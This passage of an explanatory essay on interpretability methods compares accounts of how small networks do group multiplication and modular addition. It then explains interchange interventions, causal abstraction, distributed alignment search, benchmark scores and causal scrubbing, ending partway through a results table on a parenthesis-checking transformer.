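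Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and came to a different conclusion. Their account uses cosets, the sets formed by multiplying every member of a subgroup by a fixed permutation. For example, all the permutations that send 1 to 5 form a coset. The product xy, with y applied first, sends 1 to 5 exactly when y sends 1 to some number k and x sends that same k to 5. A neuron can check this by adding one number for x and one for y. It assigns the five possible values of k the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for x, and the same numbers with opposite signs for y. The neuron's input is the sum, which is zero if the two values of k agree and positive or negative if they differ.

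The ReLU discards the negative cases, so a second neuron with the signs reversed must handle them. Both neurons output zero when the product sends 1 to 5, and one of them is active otherwise. The outputs of 25 such checks, one for each pair of numbers, identify the product, so no neuron needs to store or multiply a matrix.

The matrix account requires the hidden layer to contain ρ(xy). The coset account requires each neuron's two inputs to take a few discrete values, with information carried only by whether they cancel. Stander and colleagues found the discrete values in over 99% of neurons across 228 networks. They found no matrix multiplication, and no matrices in the embeddings except the one-dimensional representation that records whether a permutation is even or odd. They also made changes to the networks that should or shouldn't matter under the coset account. Reversing the sign of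 one input reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which lets one neuron replace two, kept accuracy at 100% and reduced the loss from about 2×10⁻⁶ to about 4×10⁻¹³. They point out that the matrix account gives no reason to expect this.

They could also explain most of the earlier evidence. They argue that the logits resemble traces because the trace rises and falls with the number of cosets that contain both xy and z.

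Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, set a harder test by trying to turn an explanation of a network into a proof of its accuracy. They build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of inputs, they calculate a lower bound on the margin by which the ideal network prefers the right answer, and an upper bound on how much the real network's logits can reduce that margin. If the first bound exceeds the second, for example if the margin is at least 5 and the reduction at most 3, the real network must also be right. The share of input pairs that pass is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would give its exact accuracy without any explanation, so a useful explanation should make the proof faster than that.

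For the coset account, the bound was 0% on every network Wu and colleagues tried. The ideal networks preferred the right answer, but by margins smaller than the possible departures from the ideal. Wu and colleagues write that they got no useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. They think the obstacle in the matrix account is that it treats the ReLU as a black box.

Their own account combines the two. It starts from a set of vectors that the matrices ρ only ever shuffle among themselves. For the main representation of S5, this is a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has a neuron for each ordered pair of vectors (v, v′), making 25, and the circuit's score for candidate z is

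score(z) = −Σ [v · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)v′] · relu(u·v − u·v′)

where u is a fixed vector and the sum runs over all pairs. When z = xy, the matrix in the brackets is the identity and the bracket becomes v · v′, which is largest when v and v′ are the same vector. For those pairs the relu factor is zero, so the right answer avoids the largest subtractions. For a wrong answer, the matrix can shuffle the vectors so that large values land on pairs with a positive factor, which lowers the score.

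For 100 networks trained on S5, the accuracy that could be proved from this account was at least 95% for 45 of them and about 0% for roughly half, with an average of 50.4%. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. In many of the failures, the researchers found that, contrary to their account, either u varied from pair to pair or some pairs had no neuron. The account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S5 far more often than another of the same size. The first needs only 25 neurons, but the second needs at least 100, because its smallest set has ten vectors.

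A bound of 0% doesn't refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues concede that translating the account into a proof differently might have given a better bound, since some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strong. All the networks they examined had the coset pattern, as well as the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues described in the embeddings. A neuron's input weights have both properties exactly when they have the form the new account describes. Both sets of observations therefore still hold, but the earlier accounts lacked a correct description of how the neurons combine.

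I think the coset account is incomplete. It specifies which inputs must cancel but leaves the other values mostly unconstrained, and many choices that satisfy it would give a bad network. The matrix account is harder to classify. It appears to be false if it means that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, but it is roughly right as a coarser description, in which the network's outputs behave as if something had multiplied them.

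Output-matching tests supported both accounts equally, because the accounts depend on largely the same weights and the tests kept those weights and removed the rest. Chughtai and colleagues deleted what their account treats as noise, and performance did not suffer. Stander and colleagues deleted the neurons that showed no coset pattern, and accuracy was unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. Their more targeted interventions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the effects were in the same direction.

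### Clocks and pizzas

In modular addition, numbers wrap around after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a transformer trained on this task and described an algorithm that later researchers called the clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a closely related network computes the same answers with a different algorithm.

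Both algorithms place each number on a circle. On a 12-hour face, 2 sits at 60° and 4 at 120°. The clock algorithm adds the angles to get 180°, which is 6. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies at 90°, and effectively doubles that angle to get 180° as well. Adding angles requires the network to multiply numbers, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only additions and absolute values, which ReLU layers compute easily.

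The midpoint method has a weakness. The points for 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The same goes for 2 and 8, although the sums are different. This shows up in the logits. For inputs a and b and candidate answer c, the two algorithms give

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. Both are largest at the right answer, but the pizza logits shrink as a and b approach opposite sides. The trained networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

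Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that add modulo 59 with perfect accuracy, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to be uniform. They restricted the uniform-attention network to one circle at a time and fitted both formulas to its logits. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. Someone who had tried only the clock formula might well have taken 75% as reasonable support for it.

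Two further measurements differed between the networks. The first compares a logit's sensitivity to each of the two inputs. These sensitivities match under the pizza algorithm but generally not under the clock algorithm. Their similarity was 99% in the uniform-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one. The second measures how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same a − b, as a fraction of its overall variation. This fraction was 0.17 in the uniform-attention network, where a − b largely determines the logit, and 0.85 in the ordinary one. The clock account is therefore false for the uniform-attention network, but Zhong and colleagues kept it for the ordinary one.

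Two papers from 2025 dispute that there are two algorithms at all. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained networks of both kinds, along with networks that have no attention, and found that the neurons in the first layer look alike. The input to such a neuron is close to

cos(2πf(a − s)/n) + cos(2πf(b − t)/n)

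where n is the number at which sums wrap around, f is the neuron's frequency, and s and t are shifts. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also reports that each neuron has a single frequency.

The common algorithm that McCracken and colleagues propose resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. A number below 91 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two sets share one member. The network can't do this exactly when the modulus n is a prime like 59, which has no such factors. In the proposed algorithm, neurons of one frequency instead narrow the answer to neighbouring numbers on that frequency's circle, and a handful of frequencies together single out the answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies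 needed for a reasonable margin grows only with the logarithm of n, and the numbers they found in trained networks follow that pattern.

McCracken and colleagues' account is deliberately coarser. They compare it to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they say that quite different clock or pizza circuits could compute the features. If so, their account doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues. It is less secure beyond the first layer, because some later neurons in deeper transformers depend directly on a + b and the simple formula no longer fits them.

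Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go much further and claim that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the inputs to all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, rather than forming the circle that the clock algorithm predicts. These neurons were also most active in both networks when a and b were close together.

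If that is right, the clock account was wrong even for the network to which Zhong and colleagues still applied it. The question doesn't seem settled to me. The disc describes the inputs to the hidden layer, but the measurements that distinguished the two networks were of the outputs and their sensitivities. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer that the logits of all these networks should depend on a − b, but that dependence was much weaker in the ordinary network than in the uniform one. Anyone who says the two run the same algorithm has to explain that difference. The two 2025 papers also share most of their authors, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

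A faithfulness score based on correct answers would be perfect for both networks, so it could not distinguish their algorithms. Comparing logits distinguished them, but only because Zhong and colleagues had written each algorithm as a formula and compared the network's logits with the formula's. The usual faithfulness score involves no such formula, so a pruned pizza network could score well even if the researchers who pruned it believed it used the clock algorithm.

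## What does an interchange intervention test that ablation does not?

Zhong and colleagues checked their algorithms against a network's outputs. Interchange interventions also check an algorithm's intermediate steps, by testing whether swapping an activation has the effect the algorithm predicts.

An interchange intervention can test what a location in a network carries, whereas ablation may show only that the location matters. Suppose a network always adds three digits a, b and c correctly, and one location in its middle layers carries a partial sum. One researcher thinks this sum is a + b, and another thinks it is b + c. They ablate the location by replacing its activation with the average, which we can assume encodes 9, the average sum of two random digits. If the location carries a + b, the network now outputs 9 + c, which is right only when a + b is 9, or 10% of the time. If it carries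 b + c, the network outputs a + 9, which is also right 10% of the time. Accuracy falls from 100% to 10% in either case, so the researchers learn that the location matters but not which partial sum it carries.

### An algorithm as a causal model

The example is a version of one in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which proposed testing such accounts with a theory called causal abstraction. The theory starts from the observation, made in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), that in one sense we already know every causal fact about a neural network, because its weights and activation functions determine everything it does. But we still lack a description that a person can follow, and a criterion for deciding whether a simple description is true of the network or merely plausible.

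In this theory, an algorithm is a causal model. It has variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism that computes each variable from the others. The first researcher's account has one intermediate variable, S:

S = a + b

output = S + c

An intervention replaces a mechanism with a fixed value. If a, b and c are 1, 2 and 3, and we set S, which normally equals a + b, to 9 instead of 3, the output is 12. The network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables, so we can intervene on it in the same way.

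An alignment map connects the two models. It assigns S to a location L in the network and specifies which value of S each activation at L encodes. For the inputs and the output, the way people use the network settles the map. For S it is a hypothesis. Write N for the network, A for the algorithm, τ for the alignment map, and N[L←v](x) for the network's result on input x when someone sets location L to v. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

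τ(N[L←v](x)) = A[S←τ(v)](τ(x))

for every input x and every value v. (The full definition covers interventions on other parts of the network as well.) The left side intervenes on the network and then translates the result into the algorithm's terms. The right side translates first and then intervenes on the algorithm. Both routes have to end in the same place.

Matching outputs is the special case with no intervention. The condition is much stronger, but it still allows the network to have dependencies that the algorithm lacks. Location L may receive input from c, and its activation may even correlate with c, as long as the rest of the network does not use that information. A probe, which is a classifier trained to read some quantity from activations, cannot show whether the network uses the information it finds. Geiger and colleagues construct a simple network in which a probe finds information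 that plays no causal role.

### One swap, step by step

Nobody knows in advance which activation at L encodes a 9, so it seems impossible to set L to a chosen value of S. An interchange intervention avoids the problem by taking the activation from a run on another input. If the account is right, that input determines what the activation means. Call the input we want to change the base and the other one the source. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 7), the test goes like this:

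1. Run the network on the source and save the activation at L.
2. Run the network on the base, but put the saved activation at L and let the later layers compute from it. Note the output.
3. Do the same in the algorithm. On the source, S is 4 + 5 = 9. On the base with S set to 9, the output is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Compare the two outputs.

On the second researcher's account, the saved activation encodes 5 + 7 = 12, so the network should output 1 + 12 = 13. A single swap can therefore distinguish the accounts when ablation could not.

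The choice of source matters a good deal. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the swap with (4, 5, 6), which is fine for their purpose but would give 12 on both accounts. The table shows what the network would output from base (1, 2, 3), depending on what L carries:

| L carries | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 7) | Source (4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| a + b | 12 | 12 | 13 |
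| b + c | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 | 18 |

The output is always the base's answer, 6, plus the change in whichever numbers L carries. All three numbers rise by 3 from the base to the source (4, 5, 6), so the output is the same whichever pair L carries. The source (4, 5, 7) distinguishes a + b from b + c, but b + c and a + c still give the same output. Only the last source distinguishes all five possibilities.

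### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers usually run many swaps and report the share that come out as predicted. For a set D of pairs of base x and source s,

IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[ N[L←s](x) = A[S←s](x) ]

where the sum runs over the pairs, L←s means that L takes the value it has on the source, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

If the base and source are always the same input, the swap puts back the activation that was already there. Neither the network's output nor the algorithm's changes, so IIA is the share of inputs on which the two agree. For an algorithm that solves the task, that share is the network's accuracy, so every correct algorithm gets the same score whatever its intermediate variables. A milder version of this problem occurs whenever the source and base give S the same value. The predicted output doesn't change on such a pair, so a location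 with no effect on the output passes.

How much these pairs inflate the score depends on the task. With random digits, the a + b and b + c accounts make the same prediction only when a and c change by the same amount, which happens in 6.7% of pairs. If the network uses a + b, the b + c account therefore still gets an IIA of about 7%. The inflation is much larger in tasks with only two possible answers.

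Unlike zero ablation or added noise, swapping only gives a component values that it would really have on some input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, that several studies prefer swapping for this reason. However, the swapped value and the values in the rest of the network can still form a combination that no input produces, as with the hidden values 2 and 0 in the XOR network.

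### Variables spread over several neurons

The 2021 study searched for each variable by trying candidate locations one at a time. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another when both contain quantifiers and negations. The study's algorithm worked up a tree from words to phrases to sentences. A classifier built on the language model BERT, with 88% accuracy, partly implemented that structure, while an older type of network with 46% accuracy did not.

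Trying locations one by one is slow, and it also presupposes that each variable has neurons to itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can go wrong with a network of two hidden units. Its inputs x1 and x2 are 1 for true and 0 for false, and rounding the weights gives

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

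h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

output = h1 + h2 − 1.8

A positive output means true. Only the input (1, 1) produces a positive output, 0.08, so the network computes AND. The algorithm to test stores x1 in one variable and x2 in another, then outputs true if both are true. The obvious guess is that h1 holds the first variable and h2 holds the second.

Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap h1. The algorithm now has two true values and outputs true. The network has h1 = 0.60 from the source and h2 = 0.94 from the base, so its output is −0.26, which means false. The guess is wrong, although the network does exactly what the algorithm does. Its weights have merely rotated the two inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the hidden units back gives

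y1 = 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2

y2 = −0.34·h1 + 0.94·h2

which equal x1 and x2. Swapping y1 and then undoing the rotation gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, and the output is 0.08, or true. With this alignment every possible swap works.

A swap of this kind is a distributed interchange intervention. For an activation vector h, it computes

h_new = h_base + R·Rᵀ·(h_source − h_base)

The columns of R are k perpendicular unit vectors that span a subspace. Multiplying a vector by R·Rᵀ keeps only the part that lies in that subspace. The formula therefore replaces the base vector's part in the subspace with the source's and leaves the rest of the base vector unchanged.

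Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds R by gradient descent, starting from random directions. For each base and source pair in a batch, it swaps the subspace and runs the rest of the network. The loss is the cross-entropy between the resulting output and the one the algorithm predicts for the same swap. The gradient adjusts R while the network's weights stay fixed. Several variables can each have a subspace, orthogonal to the others. A further subspace holds whatever the algorithm leaves out, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as activity with no function in the behaviour.

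In the original method, the researcher must find the number of directions, k, by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, replaces this search with a learned mask. Each rotated dimension has a weight between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the source's value it takes, and training determines how many dimensions the subspace includes.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace by training on the algorithm's predictions, so a good score on the training pairs is weak evidence that the model implements the algorithm. A good score on new pairs is stronger evidence, but the intact model may not normally use that subspace.

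### Two perfect scores that meant different things

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on two tasks. In one, hierarchical equality, the input is four items w, x, y and z, and the answer is true if the equalities w = x and y = z are both true or both false. For (cup, cup, key, pen), the first equality is true and the second is false, so the answer is false. A small feed-forward network learned the task perfectly. The hypothesized algorithm computes the two equalities first and then compares them, and DAS found an alignment between this algorithm and the network with 100% IIA.

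The second task was to decide whether one sentence makes another true when the two differ in only one word, as it might if "dog" becomes "mammal". The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained language model until it solved the task perfectly. They tested an algorithm with one true-or-false variable for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, and IIA was again 100%.

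In the language model, the supposed entailment variable could be broken down into one representation of the first word and one of the second. Geiger and colleagues call it a "data structure" holding two word identities. The equality network's representation of "w equals x" could not be broken down into w and x, so they conclude that this network does implement the algorithm.

The adder shows why IIA did not detect the difference. Suppose L stores a and b side by side, and a later layer adds them. Swapping L replaces both numbers, so the output changes exactly as it would if L stored their sum. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 7), the output is 12 either way. To distinguish the two cases, one has to find a subspace of L that holds only a and swap that, which would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If L stores only the sum, no such subspace should exist.

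The perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) showed that the location had the same effect as an entailment variable, but not that the network had worked out entailment by that point. Saying "this component computes X" usually means claiming both.

### What the method finds in language models

Mueller and colleagues standardised this kind of test in a benchmark with two tracks. The circuit track scores outputs. In the causal variable track, an entrant submits a location in the model, features of the activations there, and the variable those features supposedly encode. The organisers then run swaps on a hidden test set, using only prompts that the model answers correctly.

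One algorithm for addition carries the one. In the base input "17 + 25", the units digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In the source input "30 + 47", the carry is 0. Replacing only the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. No one would expect that wrong answer unless the model had a carry variable at the location where the swap was made.

Multiple-choice questions need more carefully chosen pairs of prompts. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base prompt has options A to D and the fourth is right, while the source prompt has options W to Z and the second is right. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base, while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer X. If both prompts used the same letters,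 the two swaps would give the same answer and the test could not distinguish them.

A third task, RAVEL, consists of questions about a city's country, continent or language. Swapping the continent should change the answer to a question about the continent and leave the other answers unchanged. Half of the swaps should change the answer and half should not, so a location where swaps never change the answer would score about 50%.

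The table gives IIA in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| How the features were chosen | Position of the answer | Continent of the city | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Learned mask over single neurons | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Learned mask over principal components | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Learned mask over sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
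| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

"Neuron" here means one coordinate of a hidden vector. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Unsurprisingly, DAS did best, because it alone uses the algorithm to help construct its features, while the other methods choose from existing ones. More strikingly, sparse autoencoder features, which many researchers treat as natural units of explanation, were mostly no better than neurons.

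The scores for the answer letter show why the table should include the whole vector. Swapping the whole vector reached 100% in the best layer of the same model. Near the end of the network, the vector at the last token determines the output, so replacing it produces the source's answer whatever algorithm the model uses. The 100% score is therefore not evidence about position or lookup. The position scores are better evidence because DAS could swap the position without also bringing over the source's letter.

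The evidence is weakest for the carry variable. Judging by how Mueller and colleagues describe their test pairs, a location with no effect would match the prediction about a quarter of the time. Llama's 65% in the best layer is well above that but far below 100%. Gemma-2 2B, another open model, scored between 35% and 44% in its best layers, which they describe as no better than chance. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that linear subspaces cannot isolate. They attribute the gap between the models to Llama reading a multi-digit number as a single token.

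Mueller and colleagues also returned to the IOI circuit, to separate the position and identity signals that Wang and colleagues had found in the S-inhibition heads. They wrote an algorithm that predicts the logit difference from the two signals and measured the mean squared error of its predictions under swaps. When they assigned each signal to whole heads, the best assignment gave position to three heads and identity to the fourth, with errors of 2.45 and 2.82. DAS reduced these to 2.20 and 2.08. They take this as evidence that the signals can be separated, and the direction of the result supports them. But the two-signal account still leaves a lot unexplained, because an error of 2.20 means missing by about 1.5 logits, and GPT-2 small's average logit difference in the original IOI work was only 3.56.

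A community competition later in 2025 used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered this track, with two extensions of DAS that apply nonlinear functions while learning the features. On Llama-3.1, these raised the best-layer score from 83% to 89% for the city's continent and from 64% to 79% for its country. Only one extension was tried on the carry, and it scored 65%, the same as DAS, so this attempt at a richer feature space did not find the missing variable.

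Arad and colleagues are cautious about the gains because a flexible enough map can learn to compute a variable that the network never computes. With no restriction on the map, almost any algorithm can get a perfect score. They ask for extra controls to check that the learned features belong to the model. In their results, the simpler extension did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring.

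### Testing descriptions written by a machine

The accounts so far have been algorithms, which give definite predictions, but many claims about components are phrases such as "responds to years". In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write such descriptions for about 300,000 MLP neurons in the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL. To score each description, they had GPT-4 use it to guess the neuron's activations on ten pieces of text, then calculated the correlation between the guesses and the real values.

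Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the descriptions in two ways. In the first, which was observational, they read a description as the claim that the neuron is active on all the strings that fit the description and on no others. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them in sentences. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those strings fit the description. Over 95% of the test sentences were valid in a manual check.

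On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the strings that activated them fit those descriptions. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on a "Wednesday" but not on a "Thursday", and it also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The descriptions were still informative, since their F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons.

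GPT-4's own scores were a poor guide to which descriptions were accurate, with a correlation of −0.1 among these top-scoring neurons. Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can score well. If a neuron is active only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", half the description is wrong. But the score uses five texts that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones, and a random text hardly ever contains "2001", so the mistake almost never affects the score.

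The second test was an interchange intervention. If a neuron carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving it the value it has on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers chose a few broad concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, that covered 27% of the descriptions. They then built tasks that depend on these concepts, such as converting miles to kilometres, choosing the tense of a verb and naming a capital city.

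They then swapped groups of neurons of increasing size, picked at random, by the confidence of the GPT-4 description for that concept, or by how closely a neuron's activation tracked the relevant words. On most tasks, swapping the neurons that GPT-4 had labelled had about as much effect as swapping random ones, though neurons labelled for numbers had somewhat more. Neurons picked by their activations had far more effect than either. In the first layer, the top 20% of these accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

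Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the predicted way. Some descriptions may still be true. A neuron may respond reliably to years while hundreds of others carry the same information, so swapping it alone would do little. The experiment also merged many specific descriptions into one broad concept, so it tested whether the descriptions help to locate a concept more than whether each one is accurate. On most tasks, the descriptions were no better than chance as a guide to where to edit a model, which was one of their proposed uses.

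The benchmark results support the suspicion that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. A group of coordinates chosen with the algorithm's help can represent a variable fairly well, and directions that span multiple coordinates usually do better. Neither result resolves the problems with natural-language descriptions, which Huang and colleagues attribute partly to vagueness. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. They suggest using a programming language instead, which would bring the descriptions closer to the algorithms that causal abstraction requires.

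### Reading a score between chance and 1

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) says that a perfect IIA on every variable means each swap has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. Scores on real models are mostly lower. The theory handles these cases through approximate abstraction, which requires choosing how to measure the similarity of two results, how often each intervention occurs, and how to combine the similarities into one number. IIA counts a matching output as 1 and anything else as 0, draws the interventions from the chosen set of pairs, and takes the average. Changing any of these choices can change the score of the same account of the same network.

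In the AND network, the wrong guess about h1 fails on only one of the 16 possible pairs of base and source, so its IIA is 94%, which many people would report as a success. A location with no effect would agree on 12 of the 16, for an IIA of 75%, and a score has to be compared with at least this baseline to be interpreted. On the four pairs where the algorithm predicts a changed answer, the wrong guess agrees on three and the inert location on none. An IIA of 70% would be lower than the inert location's score here, but ten times the chance level in the three-digit adder.

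A middling score is ambiguous even when the chance level is known. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* whether an account that predicts 70% of swaps is mostly right or could be completely misleading. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, then used DAS at each of its 12 layers to look for each number, the sum of each pair, and the total.

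All three separate numbers could be found with high accuracy up to layer 4, but only the total remained by layer 11. The accuracies changed gradually in between, and no hypothesis about a partial sum was fully accurate at any layer. The sum of the first two numbers did better than the other pairs, probably because a transformer that processes text from left to right has access to the first number but not the third when it processes the second. The hypothesis that the layer carries the total scored 100% at every layer, but this result is trivial. Swapping everything that affects the answer always gives the source input's answer, so the score doesn't show the order in which the model adds the numbers.

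Pîslar and colleagues infer that the middle layers hold different quantities for different inputs, so they combine accounts. For example, a combined account might be that the model adds the first two numbers first when the first number is at most 3, adds the last two first when it is 4 to 6, and falls under the trivial account otherwise. They call the share of inputs outside the trivial account the combined account's strength. An account can reach a higher IIA by leaving more inputs to the trivial account, which lowers its strength. If it leaves every input to the trivial account, its IIA is perfect but it gives no information about how the model works.

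To assign inputs to each account, the method treats the 1,000 possible inputs as points and connects two points if swaps between them give the predicted results. If only one direction works, the connection counts as half. An algorithm then collects the best-connected inputs for each account until adding more would push IIA below a chosen threshold.

Breaking interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) down by input separates two situations that a single average would confuse. Suppose an account is exactly right for 84% of inputs, and a swap fails whenever either input is among the other 16%. IIA is then about 0.84 × 0.84, or 70%, and setting aside that 16% leaves an account that is perfect for the rest. IIA is also 70% if every input fails on 30% of its swaps with no pattern, but then no large group of inputs works perfectly, and the account may be wrong for every input even though most swaps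 happen to succeed.

At layer 7, combined accounts covered more inputs than single ones when the required IIA was 90% or higher. In a second task, on true-or-false expressions with 64 possible inputs, single accounts at layer 10 covered at most about half of the inputs with perfect IIA, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. With the threshold at 80%, every account covered every input, including accounts that describe quite different steps. An IIA of 80% on that task is therefore no reason to prefer one account over another.

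The coverage figures also need care, because the algorithm picks the inputs by which swaps succeeded and checks swaps only between inputs in the same group. An account could do well inside each group and fail when the base comes from one group and the source from another. The groups are also lists of inputs, with no stated rule for assigning inputs to them. If the network does add in a different order for different numbers, something in it must determine which order it uses, and the combined account leaves that out.

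## How does causal scrubbing test a whole account at once?

An interchange intervention usually swaps one variable and leaves the rest of the network running on the base input. If an account omits something the model needs, the swap may leave that part undisturbed, and the account passes anyway. Causal scrubbing tests the whole account at once by replacing every activation in the model, within the limits the account sets, and measuring how much of the model's performance remains.

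Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and seven co-authors at an AI safety organisation, introduced the method. A hypothesis has three parts:

- G, the model written as a graph of computations
- I, a smaller graph of the computations that the researchers think the model performs
- c, a correspondence that assigns each node of I to a node of G

Two inputs are equivalent for a node if its claimed computation gives the same value on both. If a head supposedly checks whether a number is above 3, then 5 and 8 are equivalent for that head, and replacing its activation on 5 with its activation on 8 should not hurt the model's performance. Unlike an alignment map, c doesn't specify which activation stands for which value.

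### Replacing everything the account allows

The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input x at random from the data. It supplies the correct answer for calculating the loss.
2. Start at the output and look at each node of G that feeds into it.
3. If the hypothesis gives that node a role, calculate its claimed value on x and draw a random input with the same value. This becomes the reference input for that node. Repeat the procedure for the nodes that feed into it, back to the model's input.
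4. If the hypothesis gives the node no role, take its activation on any random input. Nodes without a role that feed into the same component share one such input.
5. Run the model forwards from these replacements and record the loss.
6. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the losses.

Redwood Research illustrates this with an input of three numbers. In the account being tested, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, D checks whether either check succeeded, and C doesn't matter. Suppose the reference input is (5, 1, 7), so D is true. The algorithm might draw (2, 8, 0) for D, which also makes D true. On that input A is false and B is true, so the algorithm might draw (1, 9, 4) for A and (6, 7, 2) for B. C gets a random input. A takes only its first number from (1, 9, 4) and the other two from another random input. If the account is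 right, D should still be true, even though none of the numbers in the original reference entered the network.

The *Causal scrubbing* appendix converts the average loss into a percentage:

recovered loss = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_model is the intact model's loss, and L_shuffled is its loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs. The formula looks like the normalised faithfulness score, but L_scrubbed depends on the roles the account assigns to components as well as on which components it lists.

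Two accounts of the XOR network with two hidden units had perfect faithfulness, but they score differently under causal scrubbing. In account A, h1 counts the ones, so its value can be replaced only with one from an input with the same count. This leaves the output unchanged, and account A recovers 100%. In account B, h1 computes OR, so its value on (0,1), (1,0) or (1,1) can come from any of those three inputs. On (1,1), h1 is then 1 instead of 2 in two cases out of three, which makes the output −1 instead of 0. On (0,1) and (1,0), h1 is 2 instead of 1 in one case out of three, which makes the output 2 instead of 1. The mean squared error is 1/3, compared with 1/2 for shuffled answers and 0 for the intact network, so account B recovers only 33%.

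### A parenthesis checker

The researchers tried the method on a three-layer transformer, with two heads per layer, that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the nesting depth never goes negative. The transformer classified 99.99% of their test strings correctly. From earlier work, they believed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 compare the counts and head 2.1 checks the depth.

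| Account | Loss | Recovered loss |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 compare the counts, and head 2.1 checks the depth | 0.52 | 88% |
| As above, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% |
| Adds how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from head 0.0 | 0.53 | 88% |
| Adds instead how head 2.1 gets its information from each position | 0.97 | 77% |
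| As above, with a better description of where head 0.0 attends | 0.68 | 84% |
| Both additions together | 1.22 | 72% |

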